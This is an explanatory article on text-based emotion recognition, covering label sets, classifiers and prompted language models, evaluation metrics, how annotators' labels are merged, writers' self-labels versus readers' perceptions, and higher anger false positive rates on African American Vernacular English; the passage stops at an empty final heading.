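# Privacy, demographic bias and cultural blind spots in text-based emotion recognition

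## What text-based emotion recognition does

Text-based emotion recognition is the use of software to assign emotion labels or scores to written text, such as a tweet, a product review or a message to a chatbot. The output is usually a word such as "anger" or "sadness", sometimes several, sometimes with a number for the strength of each. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected posts together with their writers' own emotion labels. One post reads "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." It names no feeling, but its writer chose love, excitement and optimism. A reader could as easily choose joy or pride, or decide that the post expresses no emotion. Another example from the paper, "I love morning classes", is harder still because a sincere student and a sarcastic one would type the same words.

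### Four things a label can describe

Whether a label for the dove post is right depends on what the label describes. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) distinguishes several tasks that go by the same name. One is to identify the felt emotion, which other people know only through the writer's report. Another is to identify the perceived emotion, which is what readers think the writer was feeling. A third is to identify the emotion the writer is trying to convey, which may differ from the felt emotion because people sometimes hide their feelings. Some software measures only how emotional the wording is, regardless of whose emotion it might be.

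These differ for the dove post. Only the author can report the felt emotion, while readers can report the emotion they perceive and may well disagree. The wording itself expresses almost no emotion, apart from a smiley. Mohammad's list also includes the emotions that a text evokes in its readers, the emotions of people it mentions, and attitudes towards something such as a product. Detecting these attitudes is usually called sentiment analysis.

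In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 English speakers in the UK and Ireland to label what they had felt during an event and what they had expressed in a post about it, which contained text and a picture. The main emotion felt differed from the main emotion expressed in about 10% of posts. The figure was 2% for posts expressing joy and 15% for those expressing disgust. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones. Human readers and models both did much worse on posts where feeling and expression differed, which is consistent with the missing feeling leaving little trace in the post.

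Most datasets record perceived emotion, because readers are easier to recruit than authors. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), the report on a public competition covering more than 30 languages, defines its target as "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt". Mohammad observes that many systems capture only the emotionality of the wording, even when their stated goal is more ambitious. That may be enough for customer reviews, where heated language is probably about the product, but it works badly for film reviews, where sad words may describe the plot.

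Mohammad's paper is an "ethics sheet", a document that sets out the ethical considerations for one AI task before anyone builds a system for it. It lists fifty considerations, grouped under task design, data, method, evaluation, and the implications for privacy and social groups, and Mohammad offers it as one perspective among many. Mohammad says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but that they can infer some small aspect of people's emotions, in some contexts, well enough to be useful. Mohammad compares this to machine translation or web search, where the output has some likelihood of being somewhat useful and some likelihood of being inappropriate or harmful.

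The "No" depends little on how good the software was in 2021. People cannot fully determine each other's emotions, or even their own, and Mohammad finds no evidence that a person's language reveals even a substantial portion of their emotional state. Models have improved since then and may guess better about the dove's owner, but they would still be guessing, because the post does not contain the answer. The "yes" is a different sort of claim and needs separate support for each use.

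### The labels on offer

Many label sets are based on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Another psychologist, Robert Plutchik, added trust and anticipation to these. Only one of Ekman's six is clearly positive, so the dove owner's love, excitement and optimism are all labelled joy. Plutchik's scheme preserves slightly more of these distinctions because it defines love as a blend of joy and trust, and optimism as a blend of anticipation and joy.

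Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, wanted finer distinctions. They drew candidate emotions from psychology, let raters in a pilot suggest more, and tried to keep out labels that overlapped too much. Their dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments has 27 emotions plus "neutral":

- positive: admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief
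- negative: anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse, sadness
- ambiguous: confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise

Some systems give a text exactly one emotion label, others allow several, and some also rate each emotion's intensity. The SemEval competition used a scale from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which "my eyes just got really watery and I felt really scared" is rated 3 for fear, 2 for sadness and 1 for surprise. Other systems drop categories and score a text on continuous dimensions, chiefly valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how active).

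None of these sets is an established scientific classification. Mohammad notes that researchers have discredited or questioned much of the theory behind basic emotions, including the claim that some emotions are universal. Mohammad still considers categories such as sadness and pride reasonable to use, because people talk about their feelings in those terms. But researchers have not agreed on which categories to use. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, converted 48 emotion datasets to one format and counted 130 different original labels.

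### Three kinds of system

The simplest system is a word list, or emotion lexicon. People, or a program that processes a large body of text, pair each word with the emotions it tends to accompany, and the software counts the matches in a new text. Anyone can see why a text got its score, but each word counts the same way whatever sentence it appears in. "Love" would count towards joy in the remark about morning classes whatever the student meant, and a list containing only feeling words would find nothing in the dove post. Mohammad adds that words change meaning between domains, and that their associations shift over time and differ between groups of people.

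A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples. Developers start with a language model that has already learned general patterns from large amounts of text, then train it further on texts labeled with emotions, adjusting its internal weights until its output comes close to those labels. The classifier gives each new text a score for every emotion, and the software reports the highest-scoring emotion or all those above a threshold. Demszky and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, in this way.

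Such a classifier also learns the labelling habits of the people who annotated its training examples. Klinger ran several models over the same 2,000 headlines from the news outlet ABC. One classifier, trained on many kinds of text, found no emotion in 69% of the headlines, while another, trained on news, found no emotion in only 1%. Someone who used just one of these ready-made classifiers would have no warning that the other gives such different results.

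The third approach is to prompt a large language model, the general-purpose type of model behind chatbots. This requires only an instruction, with no labelled examples. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026) gives a typical instruction: "classify the emotion in the text into one of the following six categories", followed by joy, surprise, love, anger, sadness and fear. The instruction doesn't specify whose emotion to classify, or whether to choose the felt or the perceived emotion. In autumn 2026 several companies released a variant called decision models. The user supplies the permitted answers along with the question, and the model gives each one a probability instead of writing a reply.

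Large language models can use context that a word list ignores, but they too do best when the text states the emotion explicitly. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models with the human raters of GoEmotions. The correlation between model and human judgements was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people tend to spell out, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. These models were small even when the study was published, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

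Older methods remain in use because they are faster and need less hardware, which matters to anyone with millions of posts to score. In Klinger's tests, a fine-tuned model labelled some 1,200 to 1,400 texts a second on one consumer graphics card, while the prompted Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 6 a second on four data-centre cards.

### How researchers score a system

To test a system, researchers run it on texts that already have labels and count where the two agree. Suppose there are 1,000 posts, of which human labellers marked 100 as angry, and the system produces these (invented) results:

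| | Labellers: anger | Labellers: no anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: anger | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| System: no anger | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the system's anger marks that match the labellers', which is 70/120, or 0.58. Recall is the share of the angry posts that the system found, which is 70/100, or 0.70. A system can raise its recall by marking almost everything as angry, but this lowers its precision, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, F1 is 0.64.

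The false positive rate is the share of posts without anger that the system marks as angry, 50/900 or about 5.6%. The false negative rate is the share of angry posts that it misses, 30/100 or 30%. Precision is only 0.58, because 50 of the 120 posts that the system marked as angry were not angry. Someone who reads only the false positive rate could easily overlook this.

Plain accuracy, the share of all posts on which system and labellers agree, is 920/1,000 or 92%, but a program that never reports anger would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If the system had assigned its 120 anger marks at random, it would have agreed with the labellers at a rate of 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is the system's improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.59. Perfect agreement gives 1, and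 the program that never reports anger gets 0. Researchers also use kappa to compare two people or two systems. Klinger took classifiers trained on different datasets, compared their output on new texts, and found a median kappa of 0.07, barely above chance. Prompted language models agreed with each other more, at 0.49, though Klinger points out that systems can agree and still be wrong.

Performance across several emotions is usually reported as macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each emotion. It gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones, which is fair but can make the score unstable. Scores also depend on the label set, so a score means little if the label set isn't given. BERT, fine-tuned on GoEmotions in 2020, scored 0.46 on the full set of labels, 0.64 when Demszky and colleagues merged them into Ekman's six emotions, and 0.69 when they merged them into broad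 sentiment groups.

More recent scores are higher, but on an easier task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on ten social media datasets in five languages, with four emotions and one label per text. A classifier fine-tuned separately on each dataset averaged 0.717, and GPT-6 Luna, prompted without any labelled examples, averaged 0.706. Results varied widely by dataset. The classifier scored 0.778 on GoEmotions to GPT-6 Luna's 0.563, but GPT-6 Luna scored 0.854 on a set of German Reddit posts to the classifier's 0.712. The same type of classifier scored only 0.553 when tested on data from outside the dataset it was trained on. GPT-6 Luna was run with its reasoning switched off, so prompted models may be able to score higher. One test set contained only one fearful post and another only two, and a quarter of the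 macro-F1 score on each set depended on those posts.

All of these measures treat the labels as correct. If readers supplied the labels, a high F1 score shows that the system predicts readers' judgements well, but the person who wrote the dove post may still disagree with all of those readers.

### Uses and concerns

Health researchers use emotion recognition to study loneliness, depression and stress. Companies use it to track feelings about their products in reviews and posts, and to build chatbots that respond to a user's tone. Governments gauge reactions to policies and crisis messages, and literary scholars trace the emotional arcs of novels. It also has military, policing and educational uses, which Mohammad singles out as especially controversial. Some of this work combines thousands of texts to find a trend, while some scores a single person. The system often has very little information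 about that person, so it relies on patterns from other people.

Emotion recognition raises privacy concerns even when it identifies an emotion correctly. Someone who posts a picture of a dove has not agreed to let a company record their mood. Mohammad treats privacy as a matter of choice more than secrecy. On this view, inferring emotions en masse without meaningful consent invades people's privacy, even if their posts were public.

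A system can have respectable average accuracy and still misread one group's writing far more often than another's. Because the average doesn't show this difference, Mohammad asks developers to report results separately for each group.

An F1 score measures agreement with labels, but employers, insurers and police forces want to know other things, such as whether a person will do a job well or poses a danger. Belay and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses, such as detecting suicide risk, accuracy is not enough and the system should also give a meaningful rationale for its label. Mohammad goes further and advises against fully automated decisions, though emotion recognition may assist a human decision-maker as one source of information among many.

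## How emotion labels are made and whose judgement they record

Producing labels to train and test an emotion classifier usually takes four steps: choosing the texts, recruiting annotators, giving them a fixed list of emotions, and merging their answers. The choices made in these steps determine which labels count as correct when the classifier is trained and tested. Two widely used collections made this way are GoEmotions, the 2020 set of Reddit comments, and *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), for which fluent speakers labelled nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages.

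### Choosing texts and annotators

Demszky and colleagues started from Reddit comments written between 2005 and January 2019. Reddit's users lean young and male, and the site has a disproportionate amount of offensive language, so the researchers filtered heavily. To balance the emotions, they trained a preliminary model on 2,200 labelled comments and ran it over the rest. They then dropped any forum where the model labelled more than 30% of comments neutral, and removed some of the comments expressing the emotions it detected most often. An emotion classifier therefore helped choose the texts used to train later classifiers. If a forum's members expressed their feelings in ways the preliminary model didn't recognise, the forum would have looked neutral and been removed.

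Many of BRIGHTER's languages had much less text to choose from. The German texts come from Reddit and the Yoruba ones from news outlets, while the Algerian Arabic set is a novel that a bilingual speaker translated from French. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators wrote most of the sentences themselves on topics such as family. A sentence written to convey an emotion probably conveys it more plainly than an ordinary post does.

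GoEmotions had 82 raters, all native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues defend this choice by citing evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that evidence concerned tone of voice, so it offers little reassurance about slang, sarcasm or references to American life. The paper also lists the raters' origin among the dataset's likely biases. Raters saw each comment on its own, without its author or forum. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of GoEmotions which found that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing, so showing comments alone probably increased disagreement.

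The researchers recruited 122 annotators for BRIGHTER's English texts through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Such sites have few speakers of many other languages, so the researchers often had to find annotators directly. For at least twelve of the languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Swedish, three people labelled the entire dataset. BRIGHTER's labels are meant to record the emotion that most people think the speaker might have felt, and three people are a very small sample for estimating that.

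### What a fixed list leaves out

GoEmotions raters could choose several emotions for a comment, but they were told to choose only those they were reasonably confident about, and "neutral" if they were sure of none. 83% of comments had a single label. Writers seem to see more emotions in their own posts. When Li and colleagues asked social media users to label their own posts from the same list, 38% of the posts with any emotion had just one, and 22% had four or more. The two sets of texts differ, so not all of this gap comes from who did the labelling.

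A list of emotions can also create disagreement where there is little. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three annotators label 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with Plutchik's eight emotions, and let them add their own. For one sentence, the first annotator chose anticipation and fear, while the third left the main label blank and wrote "pessimism", which is arguably the same reading. In another sentence, the old man tells himself to chew a raw fish well. Both annotators chose anger and anticipation, but one added disgust and the other wrote "determination". Training a model on only the eight emotions leaves out the added words, so "pessimism" and "determination" are lost even before any labels are merged.

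### Merging the answers

BRIGHTER's annotators rated each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (high). An emotion becomes part of a text's final label if it passes two tests:

- at least two annotators gave it a 1, 2 or 3
- the mean of all the annotators' ratings is above 0.5

Suppose that five annotators rate a post for anger:

| Ratings | Annotators who saw anger | Mean | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
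| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | no anger |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.4 | no anger |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.6 | anger |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.6 | anger |

In the first row, only one reader saw anger, and rated it as intense. The mean is high enough, but one reader is too few, so the label is "no anger". In the second row, two readers saw slight anger, which is enough readers, but the mean is too low. The third row shows that two readers out of five are enough for the label if at least one of them sees the emotion as moderate, so BRIGHTER's rule isn't a plain majority vote.

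Discarding a lone vote protects the dataset against slips and carelessness, but it can also remove a correct reading. Suppose the post is "I love morning classes", and four annotators take it at face value and mark joy. The fifth recognises the sarcasm and gives anger a 3. The final label is joy alone, just as if the fifth had clicked the wrong box. A classifier trained on that label learns that such sentences are joyful, and one that predicts anger in testing is penalised. If the fifth annotator is the only one who speaks the writer's dialect, such as African American Vernacular English, the same thing can happen on every post where the dialect changes the meaning.

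Whether an emotion counts also depends on how many annotators there are. At least two must see it, and the mean rating across all annotators, with 0 for those who don't see it, must exceed 0.5. Two ratings of 1 are enough with three annotators, where the mean is 0.67, but not with five, where it is 0.4. Some English texts had 30 annotators. If five of them saw intense anger (a rating of 3) and the rest saw none, the mean would be exactly 0.5 and anger would not count.

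Demszky and colleagues used a simpler rule. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. The researchers deleted every label that only one rater had chosen, then dropped the 7% of comments that had no label left. They did this before setting aside the test set, so models' scores on GoEmotions exclude the comments on which raters agreed least. Demszky and colleagues note that these roughly 4,000 comments probably include the most ambiguous ones, and they released them along with every rater's answers. Muhammad and colleagues also released their individual ratings.

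Mohammad warns that majority voting tends to record the attitudes of the majority group. If most annotators associate a minority group with anger, for example, the merged labels will contain that stereotype and hide any disagreement among the annotators.

Dataset builders usually check their labels by measuring consistency. Muhammad and colleagues repeatedly split the ratings into two random halves and found that both halves led to the same result more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that similar annotators would produce similar labels if they repeated the work, but finding out whether the writers would agree with those labels requires asking them.

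### Asking the writer

A first-party label comes from the person who wrote the text, and a third-party label comes from anybody else or from a model. Researchers sometimes take first-party labels from hashtags, treating a tweet that ends in "#angry" as angry, but a writer who adds the hashtag has less need to show anger in the rest of the tweet. Researchers can instead recruit writers. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of collecting posts from 522 people in the UK and Ireland. Some participants wrote a new post about a time they had felt a given emotion, some donated an old post about such a time, and some donated their five most recent posts with both text and a picture. Joy was the strongest emotion in 79% of the recent posts, and fear in only 2%. Asking for particular emotions fixed that imbalance, but the newly written posts were 26% longer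 than the donated ones and described more typical events. The people willing to donate posts also differed demographically from those willing to write them.

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of writers with readers. They recruited 123 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing platform, aiming for a balance of age, gender and race (Black, White and Asian). Each person uploaded screenshots of their own posts from the past twelve months and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the 27 GoEmotions labels plus neutral. This produced 729 usable posts.

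Six other people then labelled each post. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the author's age group, gender and race. The other three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled the posts, using the same screenshots and much the same instructions. The researchers treated the author's labels as correct and scored the annotators' and models' labels against them. They also repeated the scoring after merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups, in case annotators were only confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

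| | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1, 28 labels | Macro-F1, 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Cohen's kappa between the labels writers gave their own posts and the majority label from the people or the models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Agreement was good for posts that named their emotion, such as a "joyful" post containing the word "happy". It was poor for posts like the one about the ringneck dove, for Reddit replies separated from their conversations, and for emotional-sounding posts that their writers had labelled neutral. Merging the labels into broad groups raised every score but left them far from 1, so most of the disagreement didn't come from confusing near-synonyms.

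The models beat both groups of people, but mainly on recall. They tended to tick more emotions than the posts' authors had, and they labelled only 0.1% of posts neutral, against 6.3% for the authors. Their precision was the same as that of the in-group annotators, so an emotion ticked by a model was no more likely to match the author's choice than one ticked by an in-group annotator. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what the models of December 2026 could do.

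In-group annotators did better than out-group ones, though how much better depends on the measure. Li and colleagues took each group's majority label for each post and computed its F1 against the label given by the post's author. The median was 0.29 for the in-group and zero for the out-group, so on at least half the posts the out-group's majority label had no emotion in common with the author's. Individual annotators differed much less, with a mean F1 of 0.30 for the in-group and 0.28 for the out-group. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second better indicates how much one extra in-group reader would contribute. There were too few posts from each subgroup to tell whether age, gender or race mattered most.

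The researchers tested whether a model could get the same benefit from knowing who the author is by adding the author's age group, gender and race to the prompt. The change in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0095), but the median stayed at 0.4, so the practical gain was tiny.

### How far to trust the writer

Self-labels have weaknesses too. Li and colleagues asked which emotions a post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what its author felt. Some of the posts were nearly a year old, so their authors may have been reconstructing what they had meant. The researchers judged 9.2% of the labels spurious because nothing in the post could reasonably justify them. They kept these labels in the analysis, since a label can be right even if a reader can't see the reason for it, but some may have been careless clicks. Nobody asked the authors to label the same post twice, so it is unclear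 how close even they would have come to a perfect score against their own labels.

The sample was also narrow. All the participants used one crowdsourcing platform, chose which posts to share and wrote in English. There were too few Hispanic and non-binary people to include, and everyone aged 44 to 59 was white. More than half of the posts contained pictures, so the results don't apply directly to software that analyses only text.

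However, Bagdon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer, larger study of posts with pictures (2026). They collected 7,200 posts and had three readers label each of 1,440 of them, using six emotions. Agreement between readers had a macro-F1 of 0.57, but agreement between readers and the post's author was only 0.47. Taking the readers' majority vote raised agreement with the author to just 0.48. Adding readers helps correct random mistakes, but these readers tended to share a reading that the author hadn't intended. Two models did about as well as the majority vote. A fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model for text and images, scored 0.51, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.49 without any training examples.

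Bagdon and colleagues also had writers and readers describe the event behind each post. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where the two descriptions were least alike, and 0.61 where they were most alike. CLIP's score rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when the researchers trained and tested it on the writer's description of the event instead of the post's text. So part of the problem is that posts leave out information. A stronger model may interpret a post better than CLIP does, but it would have to get the missing information elsewhere, such as from the writer's other posts.

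### When the reader's view is enough

One could reply that none of this is a failure, because most of these datasets, including BRIGHTER, were not meant to record what writers felt. Perceived emotion is also worth knowing for its own sake. A health agency that wants to know whether its announcement will frighten people should ask readers, and the mood of the official who drafted it is irrelevant. A writing assistant that warns someone their email sounds angry also needs to judge how readers will perceive it. Li and colleagues accept third-party labels for detecting toxic comments and hate speech, where the effect on others is what matters.

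This reply seems right as far as it goes, but a dataset of perceived emotion still needs annotators who read the text as its intended audience would. The perceptions of three middle-aged Londoners won't be much help if the announcement is for teenagers in Lagos. The reply also applies only when readers' reactions are what we want to measure, or a good enough substitute for it, as they usually are with product reviews.

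Mohammad considers emotion recognition better suited to tracking trends across thousands of posts than to judging individuals, because there is far more information to draw on. Averaging removes random errors, but it leaves errors that all lean the same way. Writers in the study by Bagdon and colleagues tended to leave out negative feelings, so a count of readers' labels could understate distress however many posts it covered. The count might still show whether distress is rising or falling, provided that people continue to conceal their feelings to the same extent.

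Perceived emotion is not enough to determine how a particular person feels, because an outsider's impression may be wrong in just the cases that matter. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside annotators sometimes labelled customer-service chat messages as neutral when the customers themselves had reported annoyance. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use their data to make critical decisions about individuals, for instance in health care without expert supervision. Even good agreement among annotators doesn't establish construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what its users think it does.

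### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to keep the information that merging can lose is to use a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each emotion. In the example above, the single 3 for anger becomes a soft label of 0.2, and the two ratings of 1 become 0.4. Ohman and Koufakou also tried weighting each vote by its intensity. On BRIGHTER's scale, if a 3 counted as a full vote and a 1 as a third of a vote, the single 3 would still give 0.2, but the two 1s would give only 0.13.

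A model can then be trained to predict the share itself. If p is the share of annotators who chose an emotion and q is the probability that the model gives it, the usual penalty is −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]. This is smallest when q equals p, so the best prediction is 0.2 when one annotator in five chose anger. On the Hemingway sentences, Ohman and Koufakou found that conventional yes-or-no labels could give the highest F1, while models trained on soft labels better reflected how divided the annotators were. The test used only one novel and three annotators. Its yes-or-no labels also marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, so the test doesn't show how soft labels compare with a majority vote.

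The same study shows why some researchers are wary of keeping every annotation. One of the three annotators had labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences, and the labelled sentences were not the obviously emotional ones. Ohman and Koufakou knew that this annotator had left similar gaps in other work, so they attributed the blanks to a lack of engagement and treated them as missing data, not as judgements that Hemingway's sentences were unemotional. Researchers rarely know this much about anonymous crowdworkers. Mohammad also asks how to separate rare but valid opinions from mistakes and malice, and what to do with racist or sexist opinions.

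Another approach is to model the annotators. Training a separate model for each one takes a lot of computation, and some annotators label very few texts. In GoEmotions, the number of comments per rater ranged from 3 to about 4,800. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore grouped annotators by how often they agreed on texts they had in common. Eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin, for example, formed three groups. A model then learned to predict each group's label. This method needs only anonymous ID numbers, whereas some earlier methods required details such as the annotators' race, politics and religion.

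Belay and colleagues found that grouping worked better than either majority voting or modelling each annotator across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering emotion, sentiment and hate speech. But they scored all the methods against majority-vote labels. Their result shows that minority readings help a model predict the majority's answer, but a model could do well on this test without ever reporting a minority reading. A better test is whether a system reproduces the full spread of answers. According to *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026), a competition called Learning with Disagreements scores systems this way.

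When researchers look at individual readings, the gains have been modest. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels and per-annotator models on sexism in Arabic comments, a different task with a similar problem. The methods had more effect on which comments the models and annotators agreed on than on how closely they agreed overall. The soft-label models were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at predicting which comments people would dispute. Giving large language models a few examples of each annotator's labels and asking them to imitate that annotator brought no consistent improvement either.

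Even with a perfect soft label, a system still has to decide how to act. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) notes that earlier methods generally converted their probabilities back into a single label at the end. A chatbot that receives a probability of 0.2 for anger must likewise choose between a cheerful reply and a careful one. If it acts only on probabilities above 0.5, the sarcastic student gets the cheerful reply, just as under the majority vote. A threshold of 0.15 would catch the sarcasm, but it would also flag every post that one annotator in five had misread as angry.

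## Error rates by the writer's dialect, gender and race

To find out whose writing a classifier mislabels most often, researchers calculate disaggregated results, meaning a separate error rate for each group of writers. This requires good labels for every group, because if annotators make the same mistakes with a dialect as the classifier does, the test will count those mistakes as correct answers. Two recent studies avoided this problem, one by having speakers of the dialect label the text and the other by using labels that writers had given their own posts.

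### Anger in African American Vernacular English

Many African American communities use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "I be out every Friday", for example, "be" marks a habit, and in "she done left already", "done" marks a completed action. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how emotion classifiers handle AAVE and General American English, the variety without noticeable ethnic or regional markers that is common in the media and universities.

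The researchers started with 5.8 million tweets posted from Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. Removing very short tweets and those with links left 2.7 million. The tweets weren't labeled by dialect, so the researchers gave each one a dialect density score. Their software looked for features such as habitual "be", a missing "is" (as in "She a nurse"), "ain't" and regional slang, scored each feature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. A tweet that scored 0.07 or more counted as AAVE-dense.

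The score is rough because it relies partly on language-processing tools that are less accurate on AAVE. It also measures dialect, which is an imperfect guide to race because many African Americans don't use AAVE and some other people do. Still, the scores produced a plausible map of the city. Tweets' scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the percentage of African American residents in the neighbourhood and −0.66 with the percentage of White residents.

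Twelve annotators labelled 875 of the tweets, about half of them AAVE-dense, for joy, love, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Three were African American AAVE speakers, and only their labels counted for the AAVE-dense tweets, while all twelve annotators' labels counted for the rest. The study therefore measures emotion as perceived by readers who know the dialect.

Dorn and colleagues tested seven systems. A word list and two small open language models, Llama 3.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, barely matched human labels better than chance. The other four did better:

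- SpanEmo, a fine-tuned classifier popular in social science research
- a version of the language model RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions
- GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024
- Latimer, a GPT-based model whose developers fine-tuned it on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications

All four models had a false positive rate for anger that was more than twice as high on AAVE as on General American English. SpanEmo marked as angry 60% of the AAVE-dense tweets in which in-group annotators had found no anger, compared with 25% for General American English. GPT-4o-mini had a much lower average rate, 12%, but the largest disparity, with a rate 2.8 times as high on AAVE. If both halves of the sample counted equally, its rates would be about 6% on General American English and 18% on AAVE.

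SpanEmo's rates are very high partly because the researchers counted an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05. A higher threshold would lower both rates, and might narrow or widen the gap between them. But GPT-4o-mini listed the emotions in each tweet without a threshold, and its disparity was at least as large.

Disgust followed a similar pattern in three of the four systems, with a disparity of 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in AAVE-dense tweets as in the others, Latimer 3.5 times as often and SpanEmo 1.8 times as often. GPT-4o-mini's average miss rate for joy was 9%, so it still detected most of the joy in both dialects.

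### How the average hid the difference

Someone who looked only at the usual scores would have noticed very little of this. Here are each system's precision and recall, averaged over the emotions, next to its disparity for anger:

| | Precision, all tweets | Precision, AAVE-dense | Recall, all tweets | Recall, AAVE-dense | False positive rate for anger, AAVE ÷ General American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
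| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 2.8 |
| Latimer | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa (GoEmotions) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| SpanEmo | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.3 |

"All tweets" includes the AAVE-dense half, so the gap between the two halves is roughly twice the gap shown in the table, but still small. Three of the four systems had slightly higher precision on AAVE.

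One reason is that the averages cover several emotions, and errors on different emotions can cancel out. On AAVE-dense tweets, the systems reported too much anger but were less likely to report joy that wasn't there.

Precision can also hide a high false positive rate for a single emotion, because precision depends on how common that emotion is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a system labels 400 tweets in each dialect and finds 80% of the angry ones in both. Of the General American tweets, 40 are angry, and the false positive rate on the other 360 is 10%. The system labels 32 tweets as angry correctly and 36 wrongly, for a precision of 0.47. Of the AAVE tweets, 120 are angry, and the false positive rate on the other 280 is 25%. The system labels 96 as angry correctly and 70 wrongly, for a precision of 0.58. Precision is higher for AAVE, even though AAVE tweets that aren't angry are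 two and a half times as likely to be labeled angry as General American ones.

### Profanity and grammar

Dorn and colleagues then estimated how strongly each dialect feature affected the labels each person or system gave. Profanity accounted for much of the difference. Averaged over the emotions, the n-word had an effect of 0.17 on the labels of in-group annotators, 0.20 on those of the four stronger systems, and 0.29 on those of out-group annotators. For compounds such as "random-ass", the figures were 0.17, 0.24 and 0.21, in the same order. In-group annotators gave these words less weight, probably because they could tell when a word was affectionate or funny. Dorn and colleagues note that White readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, though it often signals banter among African Americans.

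The four systems generally agreed more with the out-group annotators than with the in-group annotators about joy, anger and disgust. This would be expected if the systems had learned from labels by people who don't speak AAVE, but the study didn't trace their training data. The in-group annotators marked more anger than the out-group did, but in different tweets, so reluctance to label tweets angry doesn't explain the systems' lower agreement with them.

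Two of the features in the study's dialect density score are profanity, so AAVE-dense tweets were bound to contain more of it. The error rates don't show how much of the disparity comes from swearing and how much from the rest of the dialect.

A later experiment helps to separate the two. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) took 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation in standard American English and made an AAVE version of each. The AAVE versions kept the same content and added features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and "-in'" for "-ing", but no swear words. Nineteen language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each message was angry. All 19 judged the AAVE versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant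 for nine of them.

These models are newer than those Dorn and colleagues tested, but they also predate the strongest models of December 2026. The experiment suggests that swearing isn't the whole explanation and that the problem didn't end with GPT-4o-mini. But it doesn't give an error rate, because no AAVE speakers labelled the messages. One of the added features was "real" as an intensifier, which could make a complaint stronger if the standard version had no equivalent. All the messages were already confrontational, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have found anger in a joke.

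### Anger on the map

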